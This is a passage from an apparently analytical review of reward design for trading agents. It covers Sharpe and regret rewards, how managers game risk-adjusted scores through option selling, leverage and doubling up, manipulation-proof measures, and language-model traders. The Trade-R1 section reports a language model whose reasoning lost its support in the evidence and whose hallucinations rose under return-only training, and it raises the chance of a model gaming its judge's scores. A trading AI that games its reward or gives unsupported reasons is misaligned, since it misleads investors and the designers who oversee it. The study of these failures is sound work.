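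The regret reward produced the highest return every time because of how it is calculated. It equals the average return of the agent's allocation over the next 14 business days minus that of the hindsight allocation. The hindsight allocation depends on prices and, through trading costs, on the agent's previous holdings, but not on its current choice, so subtracting it doesn't change which choice scores best. Although the calculation includes a Sharpe ratio, the agent is in effect rewarded for its own return over those 14 days, with almost no penalty for risk. This is consistent with its 26.6% drawdown during the pandemic.

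Karzanov and colleagues also trained agents on the portfolio's current return, but these overfitted and failed to find a profitable strategy for new data. Averaging over 14 days may have helped the regret agents, since it cuts the standard deviation of independent daily noise by a factor of 3.7. The regret agents also trained with trading costs that rose gradually, while the researchers say the other two rewards did not explicitly account for costs. This difference could explain part of the regret agents' lead.

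### Comparing portfolios on the same prices

*AllocFlow* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reduces the noise in a Sharpe reward. Its model trades 20 cryptocurrency futures and first learns to imitate an existing strategy. In a second stage, it proposes eight portfolios at a time. The algorithm scales all eight to the same total size, calculates each one's Sharpe ratio over the next 24 hours, and adjusts the model towards the better ones. Because the eight portfolios are scored on identical prices, much of the market noise cancels out. The fixed size also stops the model from raising its score with more leverage.

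The second stage raised the Sharpe ratio after fees from 0.95 to 2.19 over the next 14 months of unseen prices. This is the clearest case here of training on a measure improving that measure on new data, though 14 months in one market is a short test. The annual return also rose, from 27.8% to 51.4%, so the model may simply have become better at choosing trades. When Wang and colleagues varied the reward, plain return produced the highest return, the Sharpe reward produced the smallest drawdown, and a third reward, a risk-adjusted return, lost money.

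Changing the reward can also make little difference. *MLP-Initialized Reinforcement Learning for Exit Timing in SPX Short-Straddle Portfolios* (2026) trains agents to decide when to close options positions that profit if the S&P 500 moves little. It compares four versions of the reward over five seeds, and the agents' Sharpe ratios on new data range only from 1.63 to 1.68. Removing a penalty for extreme losses raised the average largest drawdown from 4.00% to 4.16%, while removing a term based on the premium that option sellers earn for bearing volatility lowered it to 3.70%. The agents started from a network already trained on examples and controlled only the exit, which probably limited how much the reward could change their behaviour.

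Saidd (2026), in *Decomposable Reward Modeling and Realistic Environment Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Forex Trading*, added penalties to a profit reward step by step and found that more penalties did not consistently improve results. Saidd measured all results on the training data, so they don't show performance on new prices.

### The comparison with mean-variance optimisation

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Portfolio Allocation*, which J.P. Morgan researchers first presented at a 2023 workshop, compares an agent trained on the differential Sharpe ratio with mean-variance optimisation. Mean-variance optimisation estimates average returns and covariances, then calculates the portfolio with the highest Sharpe ratio. Because both methods pursue the same measure, the paper does not test the choice of reward, though it is sometimes relevant to it. Both methods divided money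 among cash and 11 sectors of the S&P 500 in ten one-year tests, from 2012 to 2021.

The agent had an average Sharpe ratio of 1.17 and an annual return of 12.1%, compared with 0.68 and 6.5% for the optimiser. Their worst drawdowns were almost identical, at about 33%. These figures exclude trading costs.

The optimiser had much less information than the agent. It estimated average returns from only the last 60 trading days. For a sector with 15% annual volatility, the standard error of the annualised average is then about 31 percentage points. The agent had trained on five years of prices and also observed measures of market volatility. The study included no agent with a different reward, so its results don't separate the effect of the Sharpe reward from those of the longer history, the extra inputs or the learning method.

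Nägele et al. and Tang et al. later used the same reward and market environment but got less than half this agent's Sharpe ratio.

### Which reward won on each measure

The table leaves out Saidd's experiment, which had no test on new data, and the mean-variance comparison, which had only one reward.

| Study | Rewards compared | Best return | Best Sharpe ratio | Best on drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
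| Bertašius | Profit, Sortino, weighted, self-reward, imitation | Profit | Profit | Weighted |
| Liu and Yang, PPO | Log return, differential Sharpe, differential downside | Log return | Log return | Log return (Sterling ratio) |
| Liu and Yang, DDPG | Same three | Downside | Downside | Downside (Sterling ratio) |
| Steinmeister | Return, differential Sharpe, differential downside | Return | No figures | Return |
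| Karzanov and colleagues | Differential Sharpe, drawdown, regret | Regret in all three periods | Each reward once | Drawdown twice, regret once |
| Wang and colleagues | Return, Sharpe, risk-adjusted return | Return | Not compared here | Sharpe |
| *MLP-Initialized Reinforcement Learning for Exit Timing in SPX Short-Straddle Portfolios* | Four versions of one reward | No clear winner | No clear winner | No clear winner |

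When each algorithm and test period is counted separately, the differential Sharpe reward produced the best Sharpe ratio in one of the five tests that reported figures. Rewards based on return, including the regret reward, produced the highest return in seven of eight tests, and rewards with an explicit drawdown penalty produced the smallest drawdown in three of four. These counts are small and come from very different experiments, but they suggest that it is mainly ratio rewards that fail to produce the best result on the measure they target.

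### Why training on a ratio may not improve it

Sometimes an agent fails to maximise the ratio used as its reward, even on its training data. In Karzanov and colleagues' experiment, the drawdown-trained agents had higher Sharpe ratios than the Sharpe-trained ones in two of the three training periods. Overfitting can't explain that, because it would make the Sharpe-trained agents look better in training.

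One likely cause is that a ratio makes it hard to tell which action earned the reward. When the reward is the Sharpe ratio of the last 100 returns, the latest return accounts for only about 1% of the variation in the reward. The rest comes from earlier returns, which the agent can no longer change. A profit reward depends only on the latest period. Bertašius's Sortino reward has the same weakness as the Sharpe ratio, and the agent's inputs don't include the 100 returns that determine it. A differential reward gives the latest return more influence, but it still depends on running averages that the agent may not observe.

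Discounting can also shorten the agent's horizon. The J.P. Morgan researchers and Tang and colleagues both set the discount factor γ to 0.9, so a reward 21 trading days away counts for about 11% as much as an immediate one. The agents therefore learned mostly from rewards in the next few weeks, but the researchers scored them on a full year.

In other cases, such as Nägele and colleagues' exact Sharpe reward, training raises the ratio but the improvement doesn't carry over to new prices.

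Even a perfectly trained agent may gain little from being rewarded for its Sharpe ratio instead of profit. Suppose an agent decides each day whether to hold a position of fixed size. The position earns an average of 0.1% on half the days and 0.01% on the other half. The standard deviation is 1% on both kinds of day. An agent that maximises profit trades every day and has an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.87. One that maximises the Sharpe ratio trades only on the better days and reaches 1.12. If the Sharpe ratio is harder to learn from, mistakes in choosing days could easily lower the agent's ratio by more than this gain of 0.25.

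Differences that small are hard to distinguish from the effects of random seeds and training settings. In *AI Trading's Alpha Singularity* (2026), an agent that searches for trading signals had a Sharpe ratio of 1.33 with one seed and −3.06 with another, using the same test data and training settings. *Portfolio Optimization under Recursive Utility via Reinforcement Learning* kept its objective and test period fixed but varied the length of training episodes and the number of samples used in one estimate. Across 15 combinations of these two settings, the Sharpe ratio ranged from −1.25 to 4.00.

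More seeds would reduce the training noise, but they can't add market history. In the example with good and bad days, the gap of 0.25 would need nearly 40 years of test data to reach two standard errors. Researchers can avoid this limit by generating as much artificial price data as they need. In Saffell's simulations, each group of agents did score best on its own ratio, but the artificial market followed fixed rules, which real markets may not do.

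## How risk-adjusted scores are gamed

A trader who can't predict prices can raise their Sharpe or Sortino ratio by changing the pattern of their returns, usually by accepting a small chance of a very large loss. Most research on this concerns fund managers, whose fees and new clients depend on their scores. An agent rewarded with either ratio can learn the same strategies if it can trade options, borrow or vary the size of its positions.

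### Giving up the best returns

*Sharpening Sharpe Ratios* (Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues, 2002) starts with an imaginary analyst who always knows which companies in an industry will do better than the rest. Each year the analyst buys the better half and sells the worse half short. On US share prices from 1981 to 1999, this strategy would have made between 46% and 101% a year, averaged across industries. Its Sharpe ratio would have been only 4.26, because the ratio treats the variation between good and spectacular years as risk.

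If the analyst could discard all return above the worst year's 46%, every year would return 46% and the Sharpe ratio would be infinite. *Monotone Sharpe ratios and related measures of investment performance* (2018) starts from this flaw and proposes scoring a portfolio by the highest Sharpe ratio it could reach by discarding part of its return. A real manager can sell the chance of an exceptional gain to other investors instead of discarding it.

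### Selling options

A call option gives its buyer the right to buy an asset at a fixed price, called the strike, on a set date, and a put option gives the right to sell. The seller collects a premium at the start and pays out if the asset's price ends above the strike of a call or below the strike of a put. A manager who owns an index and sells calls on it gives up the largest gains in exchange for cash today. Selling puts is like selling insurance against a crash.

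Goetzmann and colleagues calculate how far this can raise a Sharpe ratio. In their example, the index has an expected return of 15% a year and a volatility of 15%, and cash pays 5%, which gives the index a one-year Sharpe ratio of 0.631. Options trade at Black–Scholes prices, so the manager gains nothing from mispricing.

For each unit of the index, selling 0.843 calls with a strike 1% above today's price raises the ratio to 0.731. Selling 0.77 calls with a strike 12% above today's price and 2.58 puts with a strike 12% below it raises the ratio to 0.743. No combination of options on the index can raise it above 0.748. Without options, the index would have to earn almost 2 percentage points more each year to reach that ratio.

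The next table shows what the two-option portfolio returns if the manager keeps the premiums, about 4.7% of the index holding, in cash.

| Index return | Two-option portfolio |
|---|---|
| +30% | +21% |
| +10% | +15% |
| 0% | +5% |
| −12% | −7% |
| −20% | −36% |
| −30% | −72% |

The portfolio beats the index whenever the index returns between about −14% and +18%. The puts start to cost money when the index falls by more than 12%, which in this model happens in only about one year in 26. A 38% fall would wipe out the account.

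The formula for the highest possible ratio explains why the losses end up in crashes. Let p be the true probability of an outcome and q the price today of a dollar paid only in that outcome, with interest added. Then

highest Sharpe ratio² = Σ q²/p − 1

and the portfolio that reaches it earns less in an outcome the higher q/p is. Investors value money most in a crash, so they pay more than the true odds justify for protection against one, and q/p is at its highest there. The ratio-maximising manager therefore sells the most protection against the worst outcomes. A single toss in the coin-toss game leaves no room for this. The formula gives 0.111, the same Sharpe ratio as any stake, because with only two outcomes every option is equivalent to a mixture of the bet and cash.

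The length of the measurement period matters too. When Goetzmann and colleagues measure the same index monthly, options can raise its Sharpe ratio only from 0.192 to 0.194. An agent scored on short steps would gain little from this strategy if its data included crashes as often as they really happen. But crashes are rare, so a few years of data may contain a premium in every period and no crash.

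Integral Investment Management, a hedge fund in Dallas, seems to have had such a record. Conrad Seghers, who ran the fund, boasted in 1998 of "the highest Sharpe ratio in the industry". Goetzmann and colleagues retell the story from a 2002 report in *The Wall Street Journal*. Seghers and officials of the Art Institute of Chicago, one of the investors, recalled him saying that the fund could guarantee 1% to 2% a month in flat or rising markets and would lose money only if the shares underlying its options fell by more than 30%. Part of the fund's strategy appears to have been selling puts on US share indices. The museum lost nearly $43 million.

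Alpha, the average return left after subtracting the part that market movements explain, has a similar weakness. In *Performance maximization*, Guasoni, Huberman and Wang derive the strategy that maximizes alpha relative to its variability for a manager who cannot predict returns. The strategy is a variant of holding an index and selling options on it. Goetzmann and colleagues add that a manager can make alpha arbitrarily large by borrowing to enlarge such a position.

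### More leverage after a bad start

A manager can also raise a Sharpe ratio without options, by changing the size of positions partway through the period on which clients will judge the fund. Suppose that 40% of the way through the period, the fund has averaged 2 percentage points a year less than cash, with a standard deviation of 15%, and the manager's strategy has a Sharpe ratio of 0.6 from then on. If the manager keeps the standard deviation at 15%, the fund will average 9 percentage points a year more than cash for the rest of the period, and its ratio for the whole period will be 0.29. If the manager triples the leverage, the future average rises to 27 points above cash and the standard deviation to 45%, which raises the ratio for the whole period to 0.40.

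The strategy is no better than before, since its Sharpe ratio is still 0.6. Larger positions make the later returns dominate the overall average and standard deviation, so the bad start counts for less. With unlimited leverage, the whole-period ratio approaches 0.43 no matter how bad the start was.

If the fund started well, averaging 14% above cash, the manager should aim for about 8% from then on, slightly less than the usual 9%, because larger swings would raise the standard deviation proportionally more than the average. Volatile early results are an advantage because the manager can dilute a bad start and protect a good one. Goetzmann and colleagues compare the manager's position to owning an option.

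The exact Sharpe reward of Nägele and colleagues gives an agent the same incentive. The agent observes the average and variability of its returns so far, so it could learn to borrow more after losses if its designer allowed borrowing.

### A five-year record without a crash

Consider a strategy that earns 1% in most months but has a 1-in-100 chance each month of losing 60%. Its true average return is 0.39% a month. With a target of zero its downside deviation is 6%, so its true monthly Sortino ratio is 0.065. Its expected log return is

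0.99 × ln(1.01) + 0.01 × ln(0.4) ≈ 0.07% a month

so an investor who reinvested for decades would gain very little.

The probability of five years without a crash is 0.99⁶⁰, or 55%. The table compares the true values with those an analyst would calculate from two possible five-year records.

| Monthly measure | True value | Record with no crash | Record with one crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average return | 0.39% | 1.00% | −0.02% |
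| Sortino ratio, target 0 | 0.065 | infinite | −0.002 |
| Mean log return | 0.07% | 1.00% | −0.55% |

Over the five years, 100 grows to 182 without a crash but shrinks to 72 with one. A steady 1% a month might arouse suspicion, but ordinary variation would hide the pattern without lowering the score much. If returns in normal months had a standard deviation of 1%, the Sortino ratio over a period without a crash would be about 3.6, still more than 50 times its true value.

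The Sharpe ratio can be gamed in the same way. *Comparison of Manipulation-proof Measures on Hungarian Data* (Rácz, 2019) describes a manager who sells an option with one month to run and puts all the fund's money in a risk-free asset. If the option expires worthless, the fund has a positive excess return with no variation, so its Sharpe ratio is infinite. Because this happens with positive probability, the expected Sharpe ratio is also infinite.

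Using log returns as the reward does not protect an agent against a crash that is missing from the record. Given the true odds of a crash, staking 65% of wealth on this strategy maximises expected log return. An agent that learns only from the crash-free record finds that log returns rise with every increase in the stake, so it borrows as much as it can. At a stake of 150%, its wealth would appear to grow by 1.5% a month, but the true expected log return is −0.83% a month, and a crash would leave it with a tenth of its money.

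A track record has to cover 298 months, or almost 25 years, before the chance that it includes at least one crash reaches 95%.

### Doubling up

Some traders produce the same pattern of returns by increasing their bets after a loss until a win recovers everything. In the coin-toss game, suppose an agent with 100 wants to make 5 and then stop. It stakes 10, and heads wins the 5. After tails it has lost 4, so it stakes 18 to recover the loss and still make 5. If it keeps losing, its next stakes are 32.4 and 58.3. The agent reaches its goal with probability 15/16. After four tails in a row, it has lost 47.5 and would need to stake 105, twice what it has left.

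*Informationless Trading* (Brown, Gallagher and colleagues, 2004) simulates traders who borrow to double up on an index over 24 periods a year. Across all outcomes, the strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 0.046, compared with 0.70 for the index. But 99.61% of the traders avoided losing more than twice their initial position, the loss at which the paper assumes they would be fired, and the Sharpe ratio among them was 1.96. Anyone who compares only the traders still employed would therefore rank this strategy far above the index.

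Nick Leeson, whose losses destroyed Barings Bank, traded in this way. In his memoir he recalled a position recovering from a £6 million loss in July 1993 after he had repeatedly doubled up. *Double or Nothing* (Brown, Gallagher and colleagues, 2004) describes a similar case at National Australia Bank, where four currency-option traders lost about A$360 million. The traders had just received bonuses of around A$200,000 each, and their superior A$500,000.

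### How common gaming is

Such scandals don't show how many managers trade this way. To find out, Brown and colleagues obtained the daily trades and the holdings of 40 large Australian share funds between 1995 and 2002, data that outsiders rarely get. The funds' returns alone were little help. Almost all had a longer tail of losses than of gains, which could result from this kind of trading but also from chance or infrequently traded shares.

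In a quarter of the funds, managers' trades showed a statistically significant pattern of doubling up on individual shares. While a holding was worth less than its previous high, they bought more of it, and they bought larger amounts the more the holding had cost and the further its value had fallen. Once it had recovered, many sold an amount almost equal to its gains. Fewer than half of the funds held significant option positions, but 72% of those positions reduced the fund's gains from a rising share or increased its losses from a falling one.

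It is less clear whether the managers were trying to raise their scores. A manager who wanted to improve the fund's Sharpe ratio would double up on the whole fund, and Brown and colleagues found very little evidence of that. Prospect theory, a psychological account of how people choose among gambles, offers another explanation. People tend to take profits early and gamble to recover losses, often judging each investment separately. Doubling up was most common in large funds, in those owned by banks or insurers, and where senior staff received annual bonuses instead of owning a substantial share of the business. Incentives could explain this pattern, although large organisations may also supervise their traders less closely. In *Double or Nothing*, a later version of the study, Brown and colleagues conclude that the behaviour is not widespread and involves a minority of managers.

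Evidence on whether fund managers add leverage after a bad start is mixed. Goetzmann and colleagues cite a 1996 study in which US mutual fund managers took more risk in the second half of the year after a poor first half, but a later analysis of daily returns disputed that finding. Hedge fund managers seemed to raise volatility when they trailed other funds, but not when they trailed a fixed benchmark.

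### A manipulation-proof measure

Goetzmann and his three co-authors proposed a replacement for the Sharpe ratio in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures* (2007). For n periods, each lasting Δt years, with fund returns rₜ and safe returns sₜ, the measure is

Θ = 1/((1 − ρ)Δt) × ln[(1/n) × Σ ((1 + rₜ)/(1 + sₜ))^(1 − ρ)]

The sum is an average of power utility, with ρ as risk aversion. The logarithm and the factor in front convert this average into an annual rate. Maillard (2017), in *Manipulation-Proof Performance Measure and the Cost of Tail Risk*, interprets Θ as a certainty equivalent, meaning that a fund with a Θ of 3% is worth as much to the investor as a guaranteed return 3 percentage points above the safe rate. Morningstar rates funds with a very similar formula.

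Rácz lists four conditions the measure must meet. It must give each fund a single score, and the score must depend on percentage returns, whatever the size of the fund. A manager without information must not be able to raise the expected score by departing from the benchmark, while one with real information must be able to. Finally, the measure must be consistent with how prices form in market equilibrium.

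These conditions lead to the power function. Θ rises with every return, so throwing away profit always lowers it. The function is also concave, meaning each extra gain adds less than the one before, so adding risk without extra return lowers the expected score. Each period adds its own term to the sum regardless of earlier results, so a manager gains nothing by changing leverage to offset a bad start.

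The formula is undefined at ρ = 1, but as ρ approaches 1 it tends to the annualised average log return above the safe rate. This is because x^(1 − ρ) is approximately 1 + (1 − ρ) ln x when 1 − ρ is close to zero. The logarithm of the average is then about (1 − ρ) times the average of ln x, and the factor 1 − ρ cancels. An agent rewarded with undiscounted log returns is therefore maximising this measure for an investor with log utility, because the agent can't affect the safe rate.

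For other values of ρ, a designer can reward each step with x^(1 − ρ)/(1 − ρ), where x = (1 + rₜ)/(1 + sₜ). In the coin-toss game, raising ρ from 1 to 3 cuts the best stake from the Kelly fraction to about a third of it.

The measure is manipulation-proof only if ρ suits the benchmark. Rácz shows that an uninformed investor does best by holding the benchmark when ρ equals the log of one plus its expected return, minus the log of one plus the safe return, all divided by the variance of its log return. For Goetzmann and colleagues' index, this is 0.10/0.0225, or about 4.4. At that value, selling options on the index at Black–Scholes prices lowers the expected score. At ρ = 2, a manager could raise the expected score from 7.8% to 11.1% by borrowing to hold 2.2 times as much of the index. The higher score would not be a sign of skill, though an investor whose ρ is 2 would approve of the borrowing.

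### Losses missing from the data

Θ is an average over past returns, so it can't include a loss that hasn't happened. The table applies Θ, with a safe rate of zero, to the strategy that earns 1% a month and occasionally loses 60%.

| Risk aversion ρ | True annual Θ | Five years, no crash | Five years, one crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 11.9% | −6.6% |
| 2 | −6.2% | 11.9% | −18.2% |
| 3 | −19.5% | 11.9% | −39.5% |

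Given the true odds, an investor with ρ of 2 or 3 should prefer cash. But a crash-free record gives 11.9% for every ρ, because risk aversion makes no difference when returns never vary. A measure is manipulation-proof if a manager can't raise its expected score by such tricks, where the expectation covers records both with and without crashes. An agent trained on many simulated histories with realistic crashes would learn from something close to this expectation, while an agent trained on a single price history gets only one record.

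Even when the data include large losses, the penalty can be small. Maillard calculated it for a range of return distributions with moderately long tails. With ρ = 3 and a monthly volatility of 6%, one unit of skewness towards losses increased the total cost of risk by only about 3%. The penalty grows substantially with volatility and risk aversion.

A related statistic looks for records that are suspiciously smooth. Rácz describes the doubt ratio, which estimates how risk-averse an investor would have to be to consider a fund no better than cash:

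doubt ratio = Θ(2)/(Θ(2) − Θ(3)) + 2

Here Θ(2) and Θ(3) are the scores at ρ = 2 and ρ = 3. A fund that averages 1% a month above cash with a standard deviation of 1% has a doubt ratio of about 200, so the crash strategy would stand out before its first crash. In a 2010 study of 1,710 hedge funds, 34 had ratios significantly above 150, and other statistical tests for manipulated returns also flagged 27 of those. A high ratio may mean that the manager is selling options, spreading reported losses over several months by valuing hard-to-price assets generously, or investing unusually well.

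### Why performance fees can always be gamed

A good measure doesn't always make a good pay scheme, because a crash can push Θ far below zero but a manager's fee normally stops at zero. *The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2007) illustrates the problem with a manager called Oz, who starts a fund with $100 million and charges the customary 2% of assets plus 20% of any return above the safe rate of 4%.

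Oz manages a $100 million fund. He sells 111 contracts, each of which pays $1 million if an event with a 10% probability happens within the year. Buyers pay the fair price of $100,000 per contract. The fund then holds $111 million, enough to pay every buyer, and Oz puts it in Treasury bills. With 90% probability the event doesn't happen and the fund reports a return of 15.5%. If it does happen, the investors are left with $4.5 million. If Oz repeats this every year, he has a 59% chance of getting through five years without a crash, and his expected fees exceed $19 million.

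The same method can imitate any record of steady outperformance. A manager who wants to multiply a fund of size w by x, relative to the safe asset, can sell wx bets at their fair price, each paying $1 with probability 1 − 1/x. The proceeds are wx − w, which brings the fund to exactly wx. With probability 1/x the bets pay nothing and the fund keeps it all. Otherwise it loses everything. Over several periods, the chance of success is 1 divided by the product of the multiples. Imitating a manager who beats the safe asset by 3% a year for ten years works 74% of the time (1/1.03¹⁰), so the imitator can expect at least 74% of the skilled manager's fees. More frequent reporting doesn't change this probability.

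Foster and Young consider three ways to change the manager's incentives:

- **Paying only at the end.** Suppose the manager of a $100 million fund gets 20% of the excess return after ten years, and the safe asset doubles in that time. Someone who fakes 3% a year has a 74% chance of collecting $13.8 million.
- **Making the manager invest in the fund.** The bets are fair, so the manager's own stake keeps its expected value, and the fees from other investors come on top. The manager may also be able to cancel the risk with trades outside the fund.
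- **Charging a penalty for losses.** Suppose the manager must deposit $10 million and forfeits it if the fund crashes. A skilled manager who could beat the safe asset by 3% a year would have earned an extra $3.44 million by investing that money privately, and so will accept the job only for a fee above $3.44 million. The imitator has a 74.4% chance of earning the fee and a 25.6% chance of losing the deposit, and breaks even at the same fee of $3.44 million. Any penalty that deters risk-neutral imitators therefore deters skilled managers too.

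The penalty result assumes that imitators don't mind risk and that skilled managers can invest their own money as profitably as their clients'. An imitator who disliked risk would be easier to deter. Foster and Young (2010) show in *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* that imitators can still capture a sizable share of the fees when contracts postpone payment, penalise poor performance or let investors reclaim past bonuses.

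A fund built on Oz's method can also pass the usual t-test, which compares the average excess return with its standard error, as Foster, Stine and Young (2011) show in *A Markov Test for Alpha*. They propose a test that compounds the fund's returns after removing the safe rate and the effect of market movements. If the manager has no skill, the expected final value is no higher than the initial value, so the chance that it grows k-fold or more is at most 1/k. It must therefore grow 20-fold to be significant at the usual 5% level. A crash-free five-year record of 1% a month multiplies wealth by only 1.82, which gives a p-value of 0.55.

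A manager also needs a lot of real talent to pass this test. To make it more sensitive, Foster and colleagues applied leverage to the returns of Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's company, and obtained a p-value of 0.00095. If Berkshire was picked as the best of 500 shares, correcting for that choice raises the p-value to 0.475, which is no longer significant.

*Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers* concludes that no pay scheme can separate skilled from unskilled managers based on past returns alone, and that investors also need to see managers' positions and strategies. The designer of a trading agent usually has both. A list of positions would reveal the sold puts on the first day, and the designer can test the policy in a simulated 60% fall before giving it any money. The test helps only if it includes the kind of loss the agent is exposed to.

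## Noisy market rewards and language-model traders

Most of a short-term return is luck, so training an agent on returns rewards many bad decisions and penalises many good ones, even when the returns are measured correctly and nobody has manipulated them. The effect is easier to see in large language models that trade, because they write out a reason for each trade, which a reader can check against the evidence.

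### How much of a return is luck

Suppose a strategy has a true annual Sharpe ratio of 0.5. A trading year contains about 25 ten-day periods, so the ratio over ten days is 0.5/√25, or 0.1. If returns follow a normal distribution, the strategy makes money in 54% of ten-day periods, compared with 50% for a strategy with no skill. An agent that learns from ten-day profits therefore receives a negative reward from the skilful strategy 46% of the time.

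Longer records reduce the luck, but slowly. Over T years, the standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is roughly 1/√T. To put a ratio of 0.5 at 1.96 standard errors above zero, the usual threshold for significance, T has to satisfy

0.5 × √T = 1.96

which gives about 15 years. Even then, a strategy with a true ratio of 0.5 has only an even chance of passing the test. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 31 years.

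Choosing the best of many backtests adds a second problem. The table shows the expected Sharpe ratio of the best of several independent strategies when none has skill.

| Strategies tried | Best ratio, one-year test | Best ratio, ten-year test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.79 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.02 |

After ten years, the best of ten worthless strategies looks about as good as the skilful one. Reinforcement learning can select lucky policies in the same way, because it tries many policies on the same prices and keeps the profitable ones.

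Published tests of language-model traders rarely rule out luck. *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs* (Zhang, 2026) audited 91 papers, 75 of which included a trading test. The median test lasted 12 months, and 51% of the tests deducted no trading costs. Only 9% of the papers adjusted their results for the number of strategies tried. Another 31% reported a number of trials, but more than half of those only repeated one strategy with different random seeds. Thirteen papers stated a Sharpe ratio in the abstract or conclusion, with a median of 2.0. A researcher could expect to reach that in a one-year test by trying about 27 worthless strategies.

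Language models add another difficulty, because a model may have read about the test period during its original training. Zhang found 51 papers whose tests might overlap with what the model had read, and 50 of them did not control for this. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 studies and found none that fully addressed model memory, trading costs or selection among configurations. According to Zhang, most of the reported advantage of language-model strategies disappeared when *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested them over two decades and more than a hundred securities.

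The choice of validation days also affects scores. EconoTimes' *Random Validation Days Inflated AI Trading Scores, Everesteer Tests Show* describes 28 runs in which AI agents ranked futures contracts. In 26 of them, the score on randomly chosen validation days exceeded the score on a private test by more than 0.2, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking. Random validation days fall between training days and share their market conditions, so they are a poor test of future performance.

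### Trade-R1: rewarding the reasoning as well as the return

*Trade-R1* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, to pick Chinese shares. Each day the model read a long summary of news and market data, along with one of 15 investment styles, such as seeking sustainable dividends or companies recovering from distress. It wrote out its reasoning and chose a few shares. The basic reward was the portfolio's return over the next ten days, minus trading costs and the return of the CSI 300 index.

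The model learned by comparing eight answers to each prompt, as AllocFlow did with portfolios of cryptocurrency futures. This cancelled out movements of the whole market but not luck in individual shares. The training data ran from July 2024 to June 2025, so it covered only about 24 separate ten-day periods, however many prompts and answers the researchers drew from them. A model can do well on such data by learning which shares happened to rise that year.

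To measure reasoning, the researchers retrieved the passages most relevant to the chosen shares. A second language model, the judge, then scored how well the evidence supported the reasoning, how well the reasoning led to the decision, and how well the decision fitted the evidence. The reasoning score s is the average of these three scores and lies between 0 and 1.

Training on return alone cut this score from 0.897 to 0.437 on new Chinese data. The hallucination rate, which measures unsupported statements, rose from 1.9% to 22.5%. The model's return over the same four months also rose, from 32.6% to 37.6%, so anyone who looked only at the return would have concluded that training had improved the model.

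Multiplying the return r by the reasoning score, the obvious fix, reserves full reward for well-supported gains, but it also penalizes losses more when the reasoning is better. If a trade loses 4%, a reasoning score of 0.9 gives a reward of −3.6, while a score of 0.3 gives −1.2. The model trained this way had an average reasoning score of 0.711 on winning trades and 0.578 on losing ones. It wrote its reasons before the outcome was known, so it must have learned to reason badly where a loss was likely, unless poorly supported picks lose more often.

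Sun and colleagues tested two other rewards. The first adds a bonus for reasoning that doesn't depend on the return:

fixed reward = r + 2s

The second changes the multiplier according to whether the trade made money:

dynamic reward = r × (0.5 + s) if r > 0

dynamic reward = r × (2 − s) if r ≤ 0

On the 4% loss, the dynamic reward is −4.4 for a reasoning score of 0.9 and −6.8 for a score of 0.3. Better reasoning now receives a higher reward whether the trade wins or loses. The model trained on this reward kept an average reasoning score of 0.966 on losing trades.

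The table compares the models from July to October 2025. Sun and colleagues trained each one five times, only on Chinese data, then tested it in both countries.

| Model | Return, China | Sharpe, China | Reasoning, China | Return, US | Sharpe, US | Reasoning, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market index | 17.9% | 3.31 | – | 10.4% | 2.42 | – |
| Untrained model | 32.6% | 2.79 | 0.897 | 16.9% | 2.18 | 0.774 |
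| Return only | 37.6% | 3.03 | 0.437 | 12.6% | 1.71 | 0.659 |
| Fixed reward | 39.4% | 3.07 | 0.956 | 11.4% | 1.47 | 0.758 |
| Dynamic reward | 37.8% | 3.04 | 0.974 | 15.3% | 1.95 | 0.777 |

### Did better reasoning make better investments?

Sun and colleagues conclude that the dynamic reward offers the best balance of return and reasoning and carries over best to a new market. The model trained with it had the highest US return of the trained models, but the untrained model earned more than any of them. Training on Chinese shares therefore appears to have made the model worse at picking American ones, though least so with the dynamic reward.

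Even that ranking is uncertain. The dynamic reward's lead over return-only training in the US was 2.7 percentage points, about 1.4 standard errors if the only source of variation is the random seed. All the models also traded through the same four months. Over a period that short, market luck gives an annual Sharpe ratio a standard error of about 1.7, more than any gap in the table. The researchers kept the test short so that it would fall after the period covered by the model's original training data. This prevents the model from recalling market outcomes from that data, but it leaves little data for evaluating the model.

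No trained model beat the index's Sharpe ratio in either country. In China, the trained models' largest drawdowns were 11% to 12%, compared with 4% for the index. An investor who borrowed to hold more of the index could have had the same return with less volatility.

The improvement in reasoning didn't transfer well either. In the US, the dynamic reward raised the reasoning score by only 0.003 over the untrained model, while the hallucination rate rose from 6.9% to 8.0%. The reward also trained the model to raise the same reasoning score that the table reports, so a higher score could mean either that the model reasoned better or that it had learned what the judge scores highly. Sun and colleagues say longer training might reveal ways to exploit the judge's scoring.

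A high reasoning score is not strong evidence of a good investment. Among the larger models the researchers tested without further training, DeepSeek-R1 had the highest US return, 21.3%, with a reasoning score of 0.471 and a hallucination rate of 37%. This result could easily be luck, but it shows why a four-month return can't validate the reasoning score.

The dynamic reward also favours volatile shares when a model's reasons are well supported, a side effect the paper doesn't discuss. When s is 1, a 10% gain has a reward of 15 and a 10% loss has a reward of −10, so an even chance of either has an average reward of +2.5. The bias disappears at a reasoning score of 0.75 and reverses below it. The model trained on this reward had the largest drawdown in China, though the drawdown of the model trained on the fixed reward was almost the same.

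Sun and colleagues argue that the dynamic reward reduces noise because it halves the reward for a lucky gain with no supporting evidence. Their argument covers only gains, and the reward also doubles the penalty for an unlucky loss with no supporting evidence, so it can amplify noise too. The experiment better supports the narrower conclusion that training on returns alone can destroy the link between a model's reasons and its trades, while a reward that checks the reasons can preserve that link in the market where the model trained.

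### Trading-R1: rewarding format, evidence and decisions

Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Trading-R1*, trained a model with 4 billion parameters to write an investment report on a share and end with one of five recommendations, from strong sell to strong buy. To handle noisy returns, they calculated smoothed returns over 3, 7 and 15 days, divided each by its recent volatility and combined them. They labelled the top 15% of results "strong buy", the next 32% "buy", and so on down to the bottom 3%, "strong sell". The reward depends only on the category, so a single very large return can't dominate training.

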